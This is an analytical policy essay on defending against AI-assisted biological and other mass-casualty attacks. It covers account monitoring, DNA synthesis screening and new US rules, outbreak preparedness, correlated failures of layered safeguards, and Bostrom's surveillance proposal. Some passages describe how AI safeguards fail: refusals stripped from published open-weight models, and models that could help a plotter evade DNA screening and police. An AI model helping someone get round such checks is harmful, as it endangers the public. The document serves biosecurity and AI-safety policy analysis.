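Monitoring an account over time can reveal intent that a single question doesn't. A student and a plotter might ask the same thing about a microbe, but only the plotter is likely to follow it with months of questions about getting supplies without attracting notice. Monitoring works best against careless people, since a more careful person would avoid it by running a weaker model at home, but past cases suggest that many attackers are careless. Both men in the Palm Springs case reportedly consulted a chatbot, and one left records that prosecutors later used.

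Deciding whether to tell the police is harder than deciding whether to close an account. Closing an account is easy to reverse, but it may leave a dangerous person free to continue elsewhere. A police report can stop a plot, but it can also bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a thriller or confiding a violent thought in order to resist it. If people expected companies to report every dark remark, some who needed help would stop asking for it. A sensible rule would combine signals, as the table does, and reserve reports for people who both express a wish to kill and take practical steps towards it, so that companies don't report people for ordinary despair.

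These measures work only if someone other than the user runs the model. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants to extend the responsibility to companies that host or run open-weight models for customers. These companies could check who is using altered versions on a large scale. That would cover the largest models, which few people can run at home, but the controls still wouldn't apply to someone running a smaller model on their own machine.

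### DNA synthesis screening

Someone who has a model without safeguards still has to make a weapon. For an engineered virus, that nearly always requires synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order from a sequence the customer sends. IFP reports that the first virus built from scratch, in 2002, cost $300,000, and that the equivalent genetic material would now cost less than $1,000.

DNA suppliers screen an order by comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and by checking the customer. In a comparison made with research partners, the guide found none of more than 200 other points of intervention, including common laboratory equipment, as promising as synthetic DNA. A supplier can learn a great deal about a buyer's intent from an order for part of a smallpox genome, but nothing from an order for pipettes. The industry is also small, with about 200 suppliers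 of gene-length DNA worldwide, of which 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

Many suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily, but not enough of them do. Researchers who tested the system found that a determined buyer could still obtain hazardous sequences. Suppliers have little commercial reason to screen, because it costs money and brings them almost no benefit. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, which is reassuring about the past but also means no one can point to an attack that screening prevented.

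IFP argues that screening is still useful when one supplier doesn't take part. In its model of how a plotter would behave at different levels of coverage, screening by a few suppliers achieved almost nothing, but its value rose quickly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers took part. The guide sets a target of 80% by 2030, with 90% of suppliers able to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A plotter who picked a supplier at random would then have a 72% chance of being flagged. That chance would fall to zero if the plotter knew which suppliers did not screen, so the guide recommends that governments avoid publishing lists of those that do.

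They compare this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars were fitted with it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because car thieves want to stay out of prison and a person who hopes to die with everyone else may not care. But even that person would want to avoid arrest before the attack, so hidden screening could deter someone who would not be deterred by the threat of punishment afterwards.

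### What the law requires of DNA suppliers

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and American DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Their open letter appears in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support makes sense because a rule for everyone would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

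Congress has not yet done so, but on 5 November the White House issued a policy for scientists who receive federal money for life sciences research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. These scientists must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will set the standards and test whether the screening works. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

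The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New ones will have to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

The main gap is that suppliers don't have to screen orders from people without federal funding. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to. Some official control would probably cover a government laboratory worker like Ivins, but it would not cover someone like Guy Edward Bartkus, who experimented in a garage. This gap matters more as AI improves. In Righetti's AI scenario, people without biology doctorates come to account for most of the expected attacks, and many of them would never have held a federal grant.

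Certification may also weaken the uncertainty that IFP wants to preserve. Scientists have to know which suppliers they may use, so a plotter can probably find out too. A law covering every supplier would mostly solve this problem. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would move toward such a law. NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

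*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays other objections from biologists, collected by the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that scientists can alter organisms without ordering new DNA, and that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

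Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the American market, which could spread the practice faster than a treaty would. IFP cites a German supplier that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. As of June, the EU had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, New Zealand had introduced legislation, and the UK had made compulsory screening a priority. But a third of gene-length suppliers are in China, and although some leading Chinese suppliers already screen, the 80% target cannot be met unless many of them take part.

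Screening appears to be worth its cost. British and European researchers cited by IFP estimated that compulsory screening in the UK would prevent £3.50 of harm for every £1 spent. That figure depends on how likely a deliberate pandemic is, which nobody knows well, but screening would still pay for itself even if the estimate were three times too high.

### Other materials and equipment

Governments already restrict many dangerous microbes, chemicals and machines. Better enforcement of these restrictions requires no new law and works whichever AI model the attacker used. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, a January 2026 article by RAND researchers and others, includes better enforcement of existing restrictions among its priorities. It also recommends checking the records attached to a design before anyone turns it into DNA.

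Restrictions are most useful when a material is dangerous, uncommon and hard to replace. Bostrom notes that they fail when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in his easy-nukes example. Explosives fall in between. Many of their ingredients have ordinary uses, so a ban would hurt farmers and manufacturers, but sellers can still report odd purchases. If the charges in the Palm Springs case were accurate, Daniel Park bought chemicals for more than two years, which gave several sellers a chance to notice.

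### Detecting and surviving an outbreak

If someone releases a disease, the remaining defences must limit its spread. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows 128-fold in four weeks, so finding it four weeks earlier could mean isolating 100 people instead of 12,800. Early detection matters most for a disease that spreads before people feel ill, because doctors would otherwise notice it only after many people were infected.

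*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus, and states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Participants ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. They disagreed about whether restricting AI models or focusing on particular hostile groups would be more useful. Early warning is valuable under either view, which may be one reason it came first. The ranking shows what participants thought they would need, and is not evidence that existing warning systems would work.

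A warning saves lives only if people can act on it. Good masks and other protective equipment can block many airborne diseases before anyone identifies them, and governments can store the equipment for years. A stockpile for people who run hospitals, power stations and water supplies could keep a society functioning while scientists develop a vaccine. Vaccines give more lasting protection but usually have to match the disease. Even in the COVID-19 vaccine campaign, the fastest in history, poor countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies, according to IFP.

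Unlike attempts to find hostile people, these measures are useful no matter how many such people exist. An early-warning system built to detect bioterrorism will also detect a natural flu or a laboratory accident. Gronvall therefore wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whatever causes the next pandemic. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also calls for investment in AI-assisted disease surveillance, diagnosis and treatments, and in the forensic work that traces an attack to its source.

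RAND's August strategy treats this kind of preparation as deterrence too. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has a title that reflects similar reasoning, that an attack looks less attractive if the target can withstand it. This could deter some people who do not fear punishment. Someone who thinks mass death is worthwhile only if nobody survives has less reason to try when many people would probably survive. It would not deter someone content to kill as many people as possible.

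### When protections fail together

Suppose a plot has to get past five protections: a model's refusals, the checks on who may use it, the monitoring of accounts, DNA screening, and the police. If each stops nine attempts in ten and they fail independently, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. A published model with its refusals removed eliminates the first three protections at once. One attempt in 100 then succeeds, a thousandfold increase.

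A model without safeguards may also weaken the protection that other organisations provide. Righetti considers an AI system that could help a plotter get past DNA screening and avoid the police. Testing each defence separately would miss this effect. A government that wants to know how safe it is should ask how well DNA screening works against people who have such a model, rather than people working alone.

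Protections can fail together even without a leak, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of attackers are novices and half are skilled, and each protection stops novices 99% of the time and skilled attackers 81% of the time, for an average of 90%. About one attempt in 8,000 then gets past all five protections, which is 12 times the rate if all attackers were equally skilled. Nearly all the successful attackers are skilled, so a test on a typical volunteer would make the system look safer than it was.

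Shared parts create a similar weakness. When NIST maintains one list of dangerous sequences for every certified supplier, it raises the standard of the worst suppliers, but an omission from the list would affect all of them. Independent tests and some variety in screening methods would reduce that danger but cause more false alarms.

The most useful extra protection is therefore one that fails for different reasons than the existing ones. A second filter on the same closed model may stop many ordinary users, but it adds nothing once the weights are public. A stockpile of masks does not depend on the model. Developers have good reason to protect weights and to be careful about publishing them, because so many other safeguards depend on the weights staying private.

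### Watching everyone all the time

Bostrom doubts that measures like these would be enough in the worst case, a discovery like easy nukes. Deterrence would fail too, because some people would act even if they were certain to be caught.

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of hostile people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would reduce by only 5% or 10% the risk from a technology that could devastate civilisation. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to cause that devastation with an unknown technology. If the answer is equally likely to fall within any of six successive powers of ten, halving their number changes the outcome only about 5% of the time. If the range is three powers of ten, the figure is about 10%. This argument applies to a technology that thousands of such people could use. When attempts are rare and usually fail, as in Righetti's model, halving the number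 of people who try roughly halves the risk. Persuading people away from violence is therefore more valuable today than it would be in Bostrom's worst case.

He thinks the remaining option is preventive policing, meaning the ability to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. To illustrate an extreme form, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch a police unit. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

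The base-rate problem would be severe but perhaps manageable. If the software raised one false alarm per person every thousand days, eight billion people would produce eight million false alarms a day. If each took ten minutes to check, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them. A large country could employ that many. The checks would be this quick only because officers could look into anyone's home whenever the software raised an alarm.

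That power is the main reason to reject the scheme under present conditions. Bostrom says his paper leaves out almost all the arguments against such surveillance, and that they might be strong. A government able to stop every small group from planning an attack could also stop any of them from organising an opposition party. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that totalitarian regimes have killed well over 100 million people, while terrorists have killed about a thousand with CBRN weapons. A measure that made totalitarian rule even slightly more likely or more durable could easily lead to more deaths than it prevented.

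The threat of human extinction would also be an unusually convenient excuse for the authoritarian abuse that Kallenborn and Ackerman warn about. Officials could claim that no intrusion was too great, and if no attack occurred, that would seem to prove them right. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider existential terrorism unlikely, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence before accepting any such claim.

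Nobody has found a technology that makes destroying cities easy, as in Bostrom's worst case, and the narrower measures he suggests for biology would fit the current danger better than surveillance. They include background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA, instead of selling synthesisers to anyone. These measures restrict few activities and don't affect most people's lives. Courts and legislatures can also limit them, for example by requiring a warrant before police see an account and by setting a date on which the powers expire. Such limits would be hard to apply to a system that records everything. Surveillance would be easier to defend if Bostrom's worst case came true, and people who now oppose it might well accept it after several cities had been destroyed.

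### Catastrophes and present harms

Hadley objects that funders of AI safety concentrate on unlikely catastrophes, especially an AI system escaping human control, while people already use AI for fraud, radicalisation and the sexual exploitation of children. "Every hour spent" on a hypothetical danger, he writes, is an hour not spent on harm that is already killing people. He thinks work on catastrophe dominates the field too much, though he does not dismiss it entirely.

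The complaint is fair as far as the evidence goes. Investigators can count victims of fraud and abuse and find out whether a policy has reduced their number. But Righetti's estimates of deaths from deliberate epidemics have very wide ranges and depend on guesses about how many people would try to start one.

Rarity alone is a poor reason to ignore the larger danger. Righetti estimates that AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year if it reached the thresholds in his scenario, and he values that loss at about $100 billion. Even a tenth of that would justify substantial spending. He calls for "action, but not overreaction", and compares the right response to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. He also points out that natural pandemics and other causes of early death need funding too, even though tens of thousands of expected deaths would be grave.

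Some defences against common crimes would also help against rare attempts at catastrophe, so the two priorities conflict less than they seem to. Testing whether the refusals developers build into their models survive tampering matters for both child abuse and biological weapons. Hospitals need spare beds in an ordinary flu season as well as in a pandemic. Hadley himself wants terrorism specialists to help AI companies design their tests, which would also improve estimates of how many people might attempt something worse. DNA screening does nothing about fraud, but it is cheap. The hardest choices concern expensive measures that would matter only in a catastrophe, such as protective equipment for tens of millions of workers. These have to be judged against the whole range of pandemics they could help with, most of which would have nothing to do with terrorists or AI.
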